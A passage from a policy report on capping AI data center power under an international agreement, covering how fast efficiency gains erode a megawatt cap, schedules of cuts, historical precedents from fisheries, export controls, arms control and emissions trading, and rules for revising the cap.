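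The frontier schedule's 29% cut constrains the party immediately, but the party can switch off its oldest chips first, so it would lose only about 20% of its computing if it bought no new chips in the first year. Installing about 380 megawatts of new chips over that year would keep its computing level constant. It installed about 667 megawatts in the year before the cap, so supply should not be an obstacle.

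Later, a falling cap makes early retirement more important. If purchases shrink in step with the cap, older chips use a larger share of the power. With chips retired after five years, the fleet's average efficiency settles at 38% of the frontier, compared with 48% under an unchanged cap. To stay at 48%, the party would have to retire chips after just under four years.

Inspectors could recalculate the cap each year from an inventory of the chips in use, rather than forecast how the fleet will change. This would keep computing constant whichever chips the party bought. But the cap would then be a limit on computing expressed in megawatts, and it would lose the main advantage of a power cap, that nobody has to count chips.

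For a cap-setter without an inventory, the frontier schedule is the safer choice.

### Offsetting better algorithms as well

Suppose better algorithms and data divide the computing needed for a given capability by s each year. To hold capability level as well as computing, the cap has to fall by both factors:

cap in year t = starting cap ÷ ((1 + g) × s)^t

With hardware growth of 40%, the cuts become very steep:

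| Yearly software gain (s) | Combined growth | Yearly cut | 1,000 MW after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 times | 29% | 186 MW |
| 1.9 times | 2.7 times | 62% | 7.5 MW |
| 3 times | 4.2 times | 76% | 0.77 MW |
| 10 times | 14 times | 93% | 0.002 MW |

The 1.9 is the gain implied by Patel and Han's small experiments, and the 3 is the rate used earlier in this report. The 10 is Epoch AI's best guess, which is meant to include gains in post-training and has an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year. Across that interval, the fifth-year cap ranges from 5.8 megawatts to less than one watt. The interval is wide partly because developers rarely disclose their training compute, and partly because benchmarks become too easy before researchers can use them to measure a long trend.

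If software efficiency tripled each year, the cap would have to fall to 10.2 kilowatts, the power of a single H100 server, in eight years. With tenfold annual gains, it would reach that level in less than four and a half. No government could sustain an AI industry while cutting the cap that fast, so lowering the cap can offset software progress for a year or two at most.

The table may overstate the cuts needed, because a party whose computing stays level would miss the extra software savings that come with larger runs. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which switching from an older design to the Transformer reduced the computing needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16.

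Barnett (2026) similarly concludes in *The Closing Window* that limits on training runs have to come down as algorithms improve, and that they stop working if a single consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model. Barnett therefore expects that restraining AI for more than a few months would also require some restrictions on research.

Steep schedules also make cheating more rewarding. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) identifies detecting hidden capacity as the task most likely to fail as limits get lower, and notes that better hardware fits the same computing into smaller buildings. An undeclared 20-megawatt site adds 2% to a 1,000-megawatt cap, but 11% after five years of 29% annual cuts. Under the schedule that also offsets a threefold annual software gain, the site would exceed the whole cap by the third year.

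### Why a common schedule cannot change the ratio

Now take two parties, A and B, with starting caps P_A and P_B and starting efficiencies E_A and E_B, which grow at yearly rates a and b. Both caps follow the same schedule, so that after t years each is a fraction c of its starting value. The ratio of their computing is

(P_A × c × E_A × (1 + a)^t) ÷ (P_B × c × E_B × (1 + b)^t)

The fraction c appears above and below the division sign and cancels:

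ratio in year t = starting ratio × ((1 + a) ÷ (1 + b))^t

The cuts cancel out, so cutting both parties' caps by the same percentage leaves the ratio where it would have been without cuts, whatever their size or timing. If a is greater than b, A pulls ahead at the same relative pace under any schedule of cuts they share. The proof assumes that both parties use all the power their caps allow, that their utilization stays constant, and that the cuts do not affect how fast their chips improve.

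Suppose A's efficiency grows by 40% a year and B's by 20%. Cuts of 29% a year hold A level. B's computing is multiplied each year by 1.2 ÷ 1.4 = 0.857, a loss of 14%, and after five years B has 0.857^5 = 46% of what it started with. Applied to the 1-gigawatt GB200 and Ascend 910C fleets described earlier, in H100-equivalents, this gives:

| Year | Cap for each | Nvidia fleet | Ascend fleet | Ratio | Margin |
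|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 MW | 1.26 million | 540,000 | 2.3 | 720,000 |
| 1 | 714 MW | 1.26 million | 463,000 | 2.7 | 797,000 |
| 3 | 364 MW | 1.26 million | 340,000 | 3.7 | 920,000 |
| 5 | 186 MW | 1.26 million | 250,000 | 5.0 | 1.01 million |

The cuts do shrink the absolute margin, removing more than four fifths of the 5.4 million it would reach by the fifth year under unchanged caps. The agreement therefore offers some benefit to a government that fears being outnumbered by its rival's AI agents, even if the ratio favors the rival. But it offers none to a government that fears falling behind, which would also lose over half of its own computing.

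No common rate of cuts would hold both fleets level. Cuts of 17% a year would hold the Ascend fleet level but let the Nvidia fleet grow 2.2-fold in five years. To hold the combined total at 1.8 million, the annual cuts would have to start at 25% and rise to almost 27%, because the Nvidia fleet would make up more of the total each year. Over the five years, the Nvidia fleet would then grow by 19% and the Ascend fleet would shrink by 45%.

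A single schedule of cap reductions keeps both parties' computing power constant only if their chips become more efficient at the same rate. The rates would match if the lag that Epoch AI expects for Huawei's chips applied to performance per watt and stayed constant, but the record since 2020 suggests that Huawei's chips are improving more slowly.

### Separate schedules

To hold both parties level at different growth rates, each cap has to follow its own party's efficiency:

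A's cap in year t = P_A ÷ (1 + a)^t

B's cap in year t = P_B ÷ (1 + b)^t

If efficiency improves by 40% a year for A and 20% a year for B, A's cap falls by 29% a year and B's by 17%. Starting from 1,000 megawatts each, the caps reach 186 and 402 megawatts after five years. The ratio of computing stays at 2.3 and the margin at 720,000 H100-equivalents, but by then B is allowed 2.2 times as much power as A.

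That extra power is safe for A only while B keeps using the chips the parties assumed when they calculated the schedule. If B filled its 402 megawatts with the best Nvidia chips of that year, it would have 2.7 million H100-equivalents, more than twice A's 1.26 million. B could match A by using Nvidia chips for just a third of its power. Under a common schedule, B could at most match A by changing suppliers. Separate schedules therefore require inspections of chip types as well as power, starting in the first year the caps differ.

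The parties would also have to agree on B's growth rate, which is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's Horinger site imply that computing per megawatt will fall from 476 H100-equivalents in August 2026 to a projected 402 in early 2028, as the operator adds Ascend 950DTs. The projection depends on an uncertain power estimate for that chip. A party at its cap would have no reason to replace 910Cs with a less efficient chip, so the realistic minimum for its growth rate is zero. At zero growth, B's own schedule would contain no cuts, while a common schedule of 29% annual cuts would leave B with 19% of its starting computing after five years.

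Either side could benefit from a wrong estimate. If B convinced A that its chips would become 20% more efficient each year and they became 40% more efficient, B's computing would grow 2.2-fold in five years without any violation.

### When the growth forecast is wrong

For a schedule fixed in advance, the allowed computing after t years, as a multiple of its starting level, is

((1 + actual growth) ÷ (1 + assumed growth))^t

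If the parties assumed 40% and efficiency grows by 60%, computing rises by 14% a year and reaches 1.95 times its starting level after five years. If they assumed 60% and efficiency grows by 40%, it falls to 51%. The table gives the result after five years for the range of planning rates recommended earlier:

| Actual growth | Assumed 30% | Assumed 40% | Assumed 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
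| 30% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 40% | 1.45 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 2.05 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 2.82 | 1.95 | 1.38 |

Lowering the cap on a schedule limits computing far more than leaving it unchanged, even if the schedule badly underestimates efficiency gains. If efficiency grows 60% a year, an unchanged cap would allow 10.5 times the initial amount of computing after five years, while a schedule designed for 40% growth would allow 1.95 times.

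Choosing the wrong metric can cause larger errors than a wrong forecast. From the H100 to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's racks improved by 15% a year in BF16 and 40% a year in FP8. A schedule based on the BF16 figure would cut the cap by only 13% a year, and computing in FP8 would grow 2.7-fold in five years. The error could be even larger for AI agents. By the rough calculation given earlier, newer chips raised the agentic capacity of the world's stock about 2.5-fold in one year at constant power. With a 29% cut in the cap, capacity would still have grown 1.8-fold.

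Trends can also break soon after the parties sign. Cotra and colleagues found such a break in OpenAI's pretraining loss in February 2026. Loss does not measure chip efficiency, so this break would not affect a schedule for hardware alone. But anyone who had used the previous three years to fix a schedule in 2025 that also offset software progress would have had to reconsider it within months.

Correcting a wrong estimate of efficiency growth takes two steps. Suppose a review after two years finds that efficiency has grown by 60% a year instead of the assumed 40%. The cap is now 510 megawatts, and computing is 31% above the starting level. The parties would first have to lower the cap to 391 megawatts, a one-time cut of 23%, and then cut it by 37.5% each year. If they changed only the yearly rate, computing would stay 31% above the starting level.

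Overestimating efficiency gains makes the cuts too large. If efficiency stops improving, each further 29% cut in the power cap would remove 29% of the remaining computing, so a long schedule needs a condition for ending the cuts.

### When a party has not filled its cap

A cut in the cap affects only a party that was using the power. If a party uses a fraction u of its cap and its power use stays constant, the schedule first constrains it after

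ln(1 ÷ u) ÷ ln(1 + g) years

where g is the growth rate used to set the cuts. At 40%, a party using half its cap has about two years before the cuts reach it. During that time its computing grows at the full rate of its own chips, or faster if it also adds power.

Unused power breaks the two-party result, because the same cut no longer reduces both sides' computing by the same percentage. Take equal caps of 10 gigawatts, as in the earlier example of a China that has enough 910Cs to use only 4. Efficiency grows by 40% on the Nvidia side and 20% on the Ascend side, and both caps fall by 29% a year:

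| Year | Cap for each | Power used by the Ascend fleet | Nvidia fleet | Ascend fleet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 GW | 4.0 GW | 12.6 million | 2.2 million | 5.8 |
| 1 | 7.1 GW | 4.0 GW | 12.6 million | 2.6 million | 4.9 |
| 2 | 5.1 GW | 4.0 GW | 12.6 million | 3.1 million | 4.1 |
| 3 | 3.6 GW | 3.6 GW | 12.6 million | 3.4 million | 3.7 |
| 4 | 2.6 GW | 2.6 GW | 12.6 million | 2.9 million | 4.3 |
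| 5 | 1.9 GW | 1.9 GW | 12.6 million | 2.5 million | 5.0 |

For almost three years the schedule favors only the side with weaker chips, because its rival has to give up power while its own fleet keeps improving. Once the cap reaches 4 gigawatts, the ratio rises again and ends at 5.0, the same as when both sides fill their caps from the start. If the Ascend side added 2 gigawatts a year, about what Huawei's 2026 output could fill, it would reach the falling cap after about 15 months.

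Actual use is probably even more uneven than in this example. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China. Epoch AI puts worldwide AI data center capacity at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025. If that power was divided in the same proportions as computing, the US had about 22 gigawatts and China about 3. If both countries had the same cap, starting at the American level and falling by 29% a year, it would not constrain a constant Chinese fleet for almost six years. China's share of power is probably higher than its share of computing, because its chips need more watts for the same work, but even at 6 gigawatts the cap would not constrain China for almost four years.

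For the cuts to work from the first year, each party's schedule has to start from the power that party actually uses. Any unused allowance delays the effect. At 40% annual growth, a cap set 40% above current use delays it by one year.

A limit on additional gigawatts, like the one proposed on Continuations, cannot offset efficiency gains. Even if the limit were zero, computing at existing sites would grow as fast as under any unchanged cap. To hold computing level, the agreement would have to require owners to shut down 29% of their remaining power capacity every year.

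## What fishing, export, arms and emissions limits show

Governments have often limited an input or a count while technology changed what each unit could do. Where the technology improved quickly, the original limit did not last. The US raised its export threshold for computers 95-fold in six years. Under a US-Soviet freeze on missile launchers, the US ended up with an average of 4.3 warheads per launcher. Fishing power grows much more slowly, and fishery managers have mostly let their limits loosen. The EU's carbon market is the best evidence that scheduled cuts can survive politically, although the EU is now considering slower cuts.

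### Fishing: limits on kilowatts and days at sea

Fisheries managers often try to limit the catch by limiting fishing effort, because boats are easier to count than fish. The EU caps the engine power of each member state's fleet, in kilowatts. From 2009 to 2016 it also limited effort in its main cod fisheries, measured in kilowatt-days (engine power multiplied by days at sea). Anticamara, Watson and colleagues (2011) measured fishing effort worldwide in the same unit and found that it was roughly constant from 1950 to 1970 and then rose steadily.

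This is the closest precedent for a power cap on AI, and even the arithmetic is similar. Hoyle (2024), in *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE*, gives the standard equation:

catch = catchability × effort × density of fish

Catchability is the share of a fish stock that one unit of fishing effort removes, so it corresponds to performance per watt. Managers limit effort, but better equipment raises catchability, an increase that fisheries scientists call technological creep.

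In 2019, Palomares and Pauly reviewed more than 50 studies of growth in fishing fleets' catching power. According to SeafoodSource, they found an average increase of 2% a year, which doubles catching power every 35 years, and attributed it to equipment such as GPS, echo-sounders and acoustic cameras. Another estimate, covering engines, gear and deck equipment as well as electronics, is 3.2% a year, which doubles catching power in 22 years.

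Estimates for single fleets can be lower because they omit some sources of creep. Hoyle reports that among Japanese tuna boats in the western equatorial Pacific, replacing older boats with newer ones raised catchability by 0.5% a year for bigeye and 1.4% a year for yellowfin between 1980 and 1998. These figures exclude new equipment on existing boats and better information about where the fish are. Hoyle concludes that most methods underestimate creep because of such omissions.

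Some of the gain from new equipment comes only as people learn to use it. In an Australian prawn fishery, trawlers with GPS had 4% more fishing power than those without it. Adding a plotter, which displays the boat's track, raised the advantage to 7% in the first year, 9% in the second and 12% in the third. Some of the gain from AI chips is similarly delayed, because their utilization rises as software matures.

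Engelhard studied British North Sea trawlers over 120 years and found that their fishing power sometimes leaped within a few years and sometimes stagnated for decades. A manager who measured creep during a stagnant decade would have badly underestimated later increases.

Managers who regulate days and hours at sea usually ignore creep, according to UBC, the university where Palomares and Pauly work. The Environmental Defense Fund advises managers to adjust their effort figures, either by measuring the rate of innovation in their own fishery or by using a model based on other fisheries. Pacific island states that sell fishing days to tuna boats adjust for the length of the boat but not for better sonar. A boat longer than 80 meters uses 1.5 days of its allowance for each day it fishes, and a boat shorter than 50 meters uses half a day.

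Scientists more often make the correction when they estimate how many fish are left, but even then they disagree about the rate. Hoyle recounts that a working party of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission failed to agree in 2020 on how to represent creep in its assessment of skipjack tuna. He advises testing a range of rates from low to high and treating zero as rarely plausible. For cod, the EU instead dropped the kilowatt-day limits in 2016 and kept its limits on the catch itself.

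Fishing is a poor guide to how fast a cap on AI computing would loosen. A manager who ignores creep of 2% a year for ten years is wrong by 22%, while a cap-setter who ignores growth of 40% a year for ten years is wrong by a factor of 29. Also, as boats remove fish, each unit of effort catches less. Hoyle cites a finding that the world's catch per watt-day was lower in 2012 than in 1950, because the decline in fish stocks outweighed decades of better technology. Performing an operation on a chip does not make the next one harder, so nothing comparable would offset the loosening of a power cap.

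### Export controls: a performance threshold that ordinary computers overtook

In the 1990s the US required licenses for exports of fast computers to countries such as China, India and Russia. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Presidents raised the threshold again and again:

| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
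| In force from January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Over six years, the threshold rose 95-fold for military buyers and 27-fold for civilian ones, or 114% and 73% a year. Five of the increases came within 30 months.

The government raised the limits because ordinary computers were becoming more powerful. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) attributes the increase to 85,000 to rapid advances in computing. A year later, the Bush administration argued that computers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would soon be widely available, that other countries would sell such machines if the US did not, and that buyers could link many small computers into a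 powerful one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed these arguments and found that the increases "were not adequately justified," according to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*.

International rules changed more slowly. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, agreed in December 2002 to revise its list. The US applied that revision a year later, raising its general control level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS (Bureau of Industry and Security, *High Performance Computer Update*, 2003). This was almost two years after the president had announced the same figure for China and Russia.

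The unit also had to change. GAO's *Export Controls* noted in 1998 that MTOPS measured a machine's raw speed but not its performance on a given application. In 2006 the US replaced it with Weighted TeraFLOPS, as GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) describes. The new unit counts 64-bit floating-point operations and gives vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, three times the weight of other processors. This fixed the comparison between types of machine, but the threshold still had to rise, from an initial 0.75 to 29 by 2018, an increase of 36% a year.

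An export threshold is set at a fixed number of operations, so it covers more and more ordinary products as they improve, until officials raise it. A power cap has the opposite problem, because it loosens as chips become more efficient, even if officials do nothing. The parties to a cap may therefore face less commercial pressure to change it, but they will also get less warning that it has stopped working.

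The pressure that raised the MTOPS threshold would apply more directly to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which requires monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Four Rubin chips already exceed that threshold in BF16. If chips keep improving, the treaty will eventually cover single workstations, and workstation makers will ask for a higher threshold.

The export thresholds were also easier to get around than a power cap would be. They applied to each machine, so buyers could avoid them by linking small computers. A cap on a party's total power would count those computers too, if inspectors could find them. Foreign companies could also sell what American companies could not, but this would matter less under a cap that bound all the main producers.

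### Arms control: counting launchers while warheads multiplied

In May 1972 the US and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I interim agreement, which froze their launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The US could keep 1,054 silos for land-based missiles and up to 710 launch tubes on submarines. The Soviet Union could keep 1,618 silos and up to 950 tubes. Negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarines but couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried.

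The agreement did not limit warheads per missile, and the US had begun deploying missiles with several independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) in 1970. By late 1978 its missile force looked like this:

| US missile | Launchers | Warheads each | Total warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Poseidon | 496 | about 10 | about 4,960 |
| Minuteman II and Titan II | 504 | 1 | 504 |
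| Polaris (each aimed at a single target) | 160 | counted as 1 | 160 |
| All | 1,710 | 4.3 on average | about 7,270 |

The number of launchers was the same as in 1970, when nearly all held missiles that could strike only one target each. The increase averaged about 20% a year over eight years.

The US had chosen not to give up MIRVs, a technology in which it led, but its lead did not last long. The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs from the mid-1970s, on larger missiles that could carry up to four, six or ten warheads. By November 1978 it had 576 silos for such missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate SALT I, said in 1974 that the US should have thought harder about a world with MIRVs before deploying them. An American negotiator who expects Nvidia's lead to keep equal power caps favorable to the US indefinitely would be taking a similar risk, although Huawei's manufacturing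 limits make a quick reversal less likely.

SALT I did indirectly limit what each launcher could hold. The parties agreed not to increase the dimensions of their silos by more than 10% to 15%. This limit failed because Soviet engineers found a way to use the silos more efficiently. They fitted the SS-19, which could carry at least three times the payload of the older SS-11, into rebuilt SS-11 silos.

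SALT II, signed in June 1979, added several limits:

- Each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981.
- Within that total, no more than 1,200 could be launchers for missiles with MIRVs, and no more than 820 of those could be for land-based missiles.
- Existing types of land-based missile could carry no more warheads than the parties had already tested on them. One new type could carry up to 10, and submarine missiles could carry up to 14.

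To make this verifiable, the parties agreed to count every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as having them, whatever it carried. Each side could watch the other's flight tests, so inspectors did not have to look inside the missiles. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to count every chip of a given model at that model's peak performance.

The treaty came seven years after the freeze and never entered into force. President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would observe the limits anyway, but the US openly exceeded them in 1986. The two sides first agreed on a direct limit on warheads in the START treaty of 1991, which allowed each side 6,000 under its counting rules.

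MIRVs increased warhead numbers mostly in a single large step. Growth in US missile warheads slowed once the planned missiles were in place, because a missile can lift only a limited weight. Chips have far more room to improve. If their efficiency grew 40% a year, it would match the 4.3-fold rise in warheads in a little over four years and then keep growing. In the seven years between SALT I and SALT II, chips would become 10.5 times as efficient.

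### Emissions: a cap that falls every year

The EU Emissions Trading System limits greenhouse gas emissions from power plants, heavy industry, and parts of aviation and shipping. Companies must surrender one allowance for each tonne they emit, and the EU issues fewer allowances each year. The size of the yearly cut is the linear reduction factor. Article 9 of the governing directive, as consolidated by the European Union (2024), contains its history:

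| Period | Linear reduction factor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2020 | 1.74% | Completed |
| 2021 to 2023 | 2.2% | Completed |
| 2024 to 2027 | 4.3% | Current |
| From 2028 | 4.4% | In law |

The 2023 reform, which set the last two rates, also removed 90 million allowances in 2024 and another 27 million in 2026. Legislators thus corrected both the level of the cap and its rate of decline. A power cap needs both corrections after an underestimate.

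The cap shrinks by a larger percentage each year than the factor suggests, because the factor is a percentage of a fixed baseline, the average number of allowances per year from 2008 to 2012. The German Emissions Trading Authority puts the current cut at 84 million allowances a year. ICAP's *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, a factsheet from a forum of governments with carbon markets, puts the 2026 cap for power plants and industry at 1,185 million tonnes. The annual cut is therefore about 7% of the remaining cap, compared with less than 2% in the first years the cap fell. Emissions from these installations were about 50% below their 2005 level at the start of 2025.

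The EU lowers its emissions cap by the same tonnage each year, so the percentage cut starts low and rises. A constant-compute schedule would instead cut power by the same percentage each year. A cap that starts at 1,000 megawatts and falls by about 29% a year loses 286 megawatts in its first year and only 74 in its fifth. Operators would face the largest shutdowns first, before they had much time to adjust. The EU's schedule gave companies a gentle start, and legislators sped it up later.

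Companies also received free allowances in return. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) values these at about €255 billion since 2013 and puts the system's revenue over the same period at more than €270 billion, about three quarters of which went to member states. Governments that earn money from a cap have a reason to keep it, but a plain limit on megawatts would not raise revenue or compensate anyone.

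In July 2026 the Commission proposed slowing the schedule by lowering the factor to 3.7% for 2031 to 2035 and 1.7% for 2036 to 2040. It argued that the present rate would bring the cap to zero around 2040, beyond the EU's legal target of a 90% cut in net emissions by then. Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Out of balance* that under the proposal the cap would approach zero by 2048 instead of 2039. They expect a large surplus of allowances to result, and want to keep the factor at 4.4% until at least 2035. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, estimates that the proposal would allow about 2 billion more tonnes of emissions, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A*.

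Peter Liese, who leads the European Parliament's work on the reform, prefers 3.4% until 2035 and 2.3% afterward, according to Euractiv's *Un député européen souhaite faciliter la décarbonisation industrielle à court terme*. His plan starts more slowly than the Commission's but would cut slightly more over the ten years to 2040, 28.5% of the baseline compared with 27%. The existing factor would cut 44%. In November, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) described a leaked compromise that gives industry concessions on free allowances and international carbon credits. Environment ministers aim to agree on a position on December 11.

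All these plans would still lower the cap every year. The 4.4% factor in current law has no end date, so opponents have to pass a new law to slow the cuts. Under an unchanged power cap, supporters of a strict limit would be the ones who need a new agreement.

The EU's system is evidence of whether scheduled cuts can last politically, but not of how a cap erodes. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever factory emits it, so cleaner technology makes the cap easier to meet without making it looser. The participants also belong to a union with common courts and a common legislature, which China and the US do not share.

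### What the cases suggest together

The speed of technological change helps explain how governments responded:

| What grew | Doubling time | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Catching power per unit of fishing effort | 22 to 35 years | Mostly none |
| Warheads per US missile launcher, 1970 to 1978 | 3.8 years | A new treaty after seven years, never in force |
| Computer speed allowed without a license for civilian buyers, 1996 to 2002 | 1.3 years | Five increases, then a new unit |
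| Computing per megawatt at 40% a year | 2.1 years | |

A power cap would loosen far too fast to be neglected the way fishing limits often are, and faster than arms negotiators managed to respond. American officials did update their export limits fast enough to keep up with computers, but they were acting alone and relaxing a rule. Two rivals that have to agree on each reduction in the cap will probably move more slowly.

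The cases give mixed evidence on whether it is better to count what a unit can do. SALT II moved toward this by limiting warheads per missile, as did the EU by relying on catches instead of kilowatt-days for cod. But the export controls counted performance from the start, and officials still had to keep changing the threshold and eventually the unit of measurement. Counting performance stops a limit from loosening unnoticed, but it also leads to disputes about measurement and constant demands for higher limits from companies whose ordinary products have reached them.

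These cases also give conflicting evidence on whether governments will tighten a limit over time. The US loosened its export threshold because American companies were losing sales to competitors that the rule did not bind. The EU tightened its carbon cap, which bound all its members, and paid industry to adapt. It is now considering slower cuts, partly because of competition from outside the EU. An AI cap that covered the US and China but left out other countries with large data centers would face the same complaint about competitors outside the limit.

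There are few examples of rival governments agreeing to reductions. SALT II would have required the Soviet Union to remove about 250 of its 2,504 launchers and bombers, a one-time cut of 10%. The EU's carbon cap is falling by about 7% a year. A power cap would have to fall by 29% a year to offset 40% annual growth in chip efficiency, and neither example is close to that. To comply, operators would have to shut down working data center capacity every year, and in none of these cases did rival governments accept such a requirement.

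## Choosing a rule for revising the cap

A power cap is most likely to stay effective if it falls automatically each year unless both parties agree otherwise, and is corrected whenever measurements show that the computing it allows has drifted too far. Periodic renegotiation is the weakest rule, because an unchanged cap allows about 40% more computing with each year of deadlock. An efficiency index or separate schedules can be more accurate, but both require data that governments may not want to share.

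| Rule | Predictability | Accuracy | Information needed | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed yearly percentage | High | As good as the forecast | Meter readings | Favors the party whose chips improve faster |
| Cut tied to an efficiency index | Medium | High, for the work the index measures | Yearly chip tests | Depends on whose chips the index follows |
| Step at each new chip generation | Low | High for the best chips, poor for fleets | Specifications and a definition of "generation" | Hurts a party that cannot buy the new chip |
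| Separate schedules | Medium | High while fleets match the assumptions | Inventory of installed chips | Preserves the ratio of computing but allows unequal power |
| Periodic renegotiation | Low | Potentially high | Whatever the parties bring | Favors whoever gains from delay |
| Automatic cut unless the parties agree otherwise | High | As good as the default | Meter readings, and evidence for exceptions | Favors whoever gains from the default |

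### Fixed percentages and steps

If the cap falls by a fixed percentage each year, operators know years ahead how much power they will have, and inspectors only need to meter power use. But the parties have to choose the percentage before they know how chips will develop. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* cites Koomey's law, the observation that the energy efficiency of computing has doubled about every 1.57 years, and warns that the trend might not last. That pace is 56% a year, so a treaty based on it would cut the cap by 36% a year to hold the allowed computing steady. If efficiency then grew by only 40% a year, the allowed computing would fall by 41% in five years. At 20% growth, it would fall by 73%. If the efficiency of the best chips stays off the assumed path for two or more generations, that is a warning sign that the percentage is wrong.

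Cutting the cap at each new chip generation needs no forecast, because the parties act only after a better chip exists. But the cuts can be very uneven. By Google's BF16 figures, the TPU v5p would have required a 6% cut in 2023 and Ironwood a 65% cut in 2025. The second cut would have made operators give up most of their power before they had many of the new chips. The parties would also argue about what counts as a generation. Nvidia's GB300 has a new name but no more FP8 performance than the GB200, while another manufacturer could spread a large gain over several updates under the old name. Inspectors would notice the problem when they found chips in use that were far more efficient than the last recognized generation.

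### Disputes over an efficiency index

Under an efficiency index, the cap falls each year by enough to offset the improvement in a published measure of performance per watt. The parties would first argue about which number format the index should use. According to *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), the energy that data center GPUs use per operation has fallen by about 31% a year in 16-bit arithmetic, but by 42% a year in the shortest format each chip supports. The cap would have to fall by the same percentage each year to hold computing constant. After five years, a 1,000-megawatt cap would be 156 megawatts under the 16-bit index and 66 megawatts under the shortest-format index.

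The choice of years matters nearly as much. The same article puts 16-bit energy use at 14.14 joules per trillion operations for Nvidia's P100 in 2016, 1.28 for the A100 in 2020 and 0.44 for the B200 in 2024. From 2020 to 2024, energy per operation fell by only 23% a year, and revising the cap at that rate would leave it at 263 megawatts.

The parties can also dispute how to benchmark useful work. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) measured how accurately AI models on local devices answer questions, relative to the power or energy they use. Over 16 months, better chips brought a 1.7-fold gain in accuracy per watt but a 5.9-fold gain in accuracy per joule. Accuracy per joule is the right measure for a power cap because a chip that finishes sooner can do more work on the same supply, and accuracy per watt ignores how quickly a chip finishes. The parties would also have to agree on the other test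 conditions that *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* lists, such as the number and length of requests.

An index could also reward a party for keeping its best chips out of the measurement. Suppose a party develops a chip twice as efficient as the best one in the index. If it submits the chip, the cap falls by half and the party's computing stays the same, but if it installs the chip without submitting it, its computing doubles. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyzed a similar problem in economic planning, where an enterprise that does well this year gets a harder target next year.

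Evidence from companies is more reassuring. *The Ratchet Effect* used nine yearly surveys from 2011 to 2019 and found that companies raise targets after good results, but it rejected the hypothesis that this weakens managers' incentives. This is weak evidence about a treaty, because governments in a race have much more to gain from hiding a chip than managers do from holding back results.

Chips on open sale are hard to hide because manufacturers advertise their efficiency. The index is more likely to miss chips that a company makes for its own use, and chips whose launch is timed for just after the yearly measurement. If operators did more work per megawatt than the best chip in the index could do, inspectors would know that the index was missing something.

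### What separate schedules require

Separate schedules depend on knowing which chips each side has installed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech method in which inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras to check that the chips stay there. Countries could start these inspections immediately if they granted inspectors access. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive, but a party that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart also recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding hidden data centers.

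Inspectors would need to know the exact version of each chip, since versions of the Ascend 950 differ in speed. They would also have to watch for imports, using import records and changes in the mix of chips in the inventory. US conditions for selling advanced chips to China limit the volume to half of what US customers buy, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*. Imports near that limit would make a gentle schedule based on Ascend chips far too generous.

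### Renegotiation and automatic cuts

Renegotiation lets the parties use the latest evidence, but a party that benefits from the current cap can refuse to change it. If that happens, the failure is easy to see because the review date passes and the cap stays the same.

An automatic cut reverses the default, so the party that wants a looser limit has to persuade the other. Erring toward a tight cap is preferable because the parties can raise it again after a year, while a year under a loose cap might allow someone to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett classes the development of such a model as almost impossible to reverse, partly because other states could not verify that its owner had deleted every copy.

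If the cap falls automatically, one side may refuse to stop the cuts after chips have stopped improving. A party with plenty of unused power under its cap would lose nothing by refusing, and could demand concessions in return for its consent. If this were happening, the inventories would show computing capacity falling, and the same government would repeatedly veto a pause. The treaty therefore needs a built-in condition for pausing the cuts.

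### How the draft superintelligence agreement changes its limits

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limits in operations and has a procedure for changing them as algorithms improve. A Coalition Technical Body can require tests of models that countries train within the limits, to find out what a given amount of training now achieves. The body's Director-General can then propose new thresholds. An Executive Council, initially the US and China, oversees this work, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. The council decides by consensus, and a proposed change fails without it.

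If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may act immediately and alone to change the training thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

The council can also amend the main text by consensus, and holds a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues say this interval may need to be shorter. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

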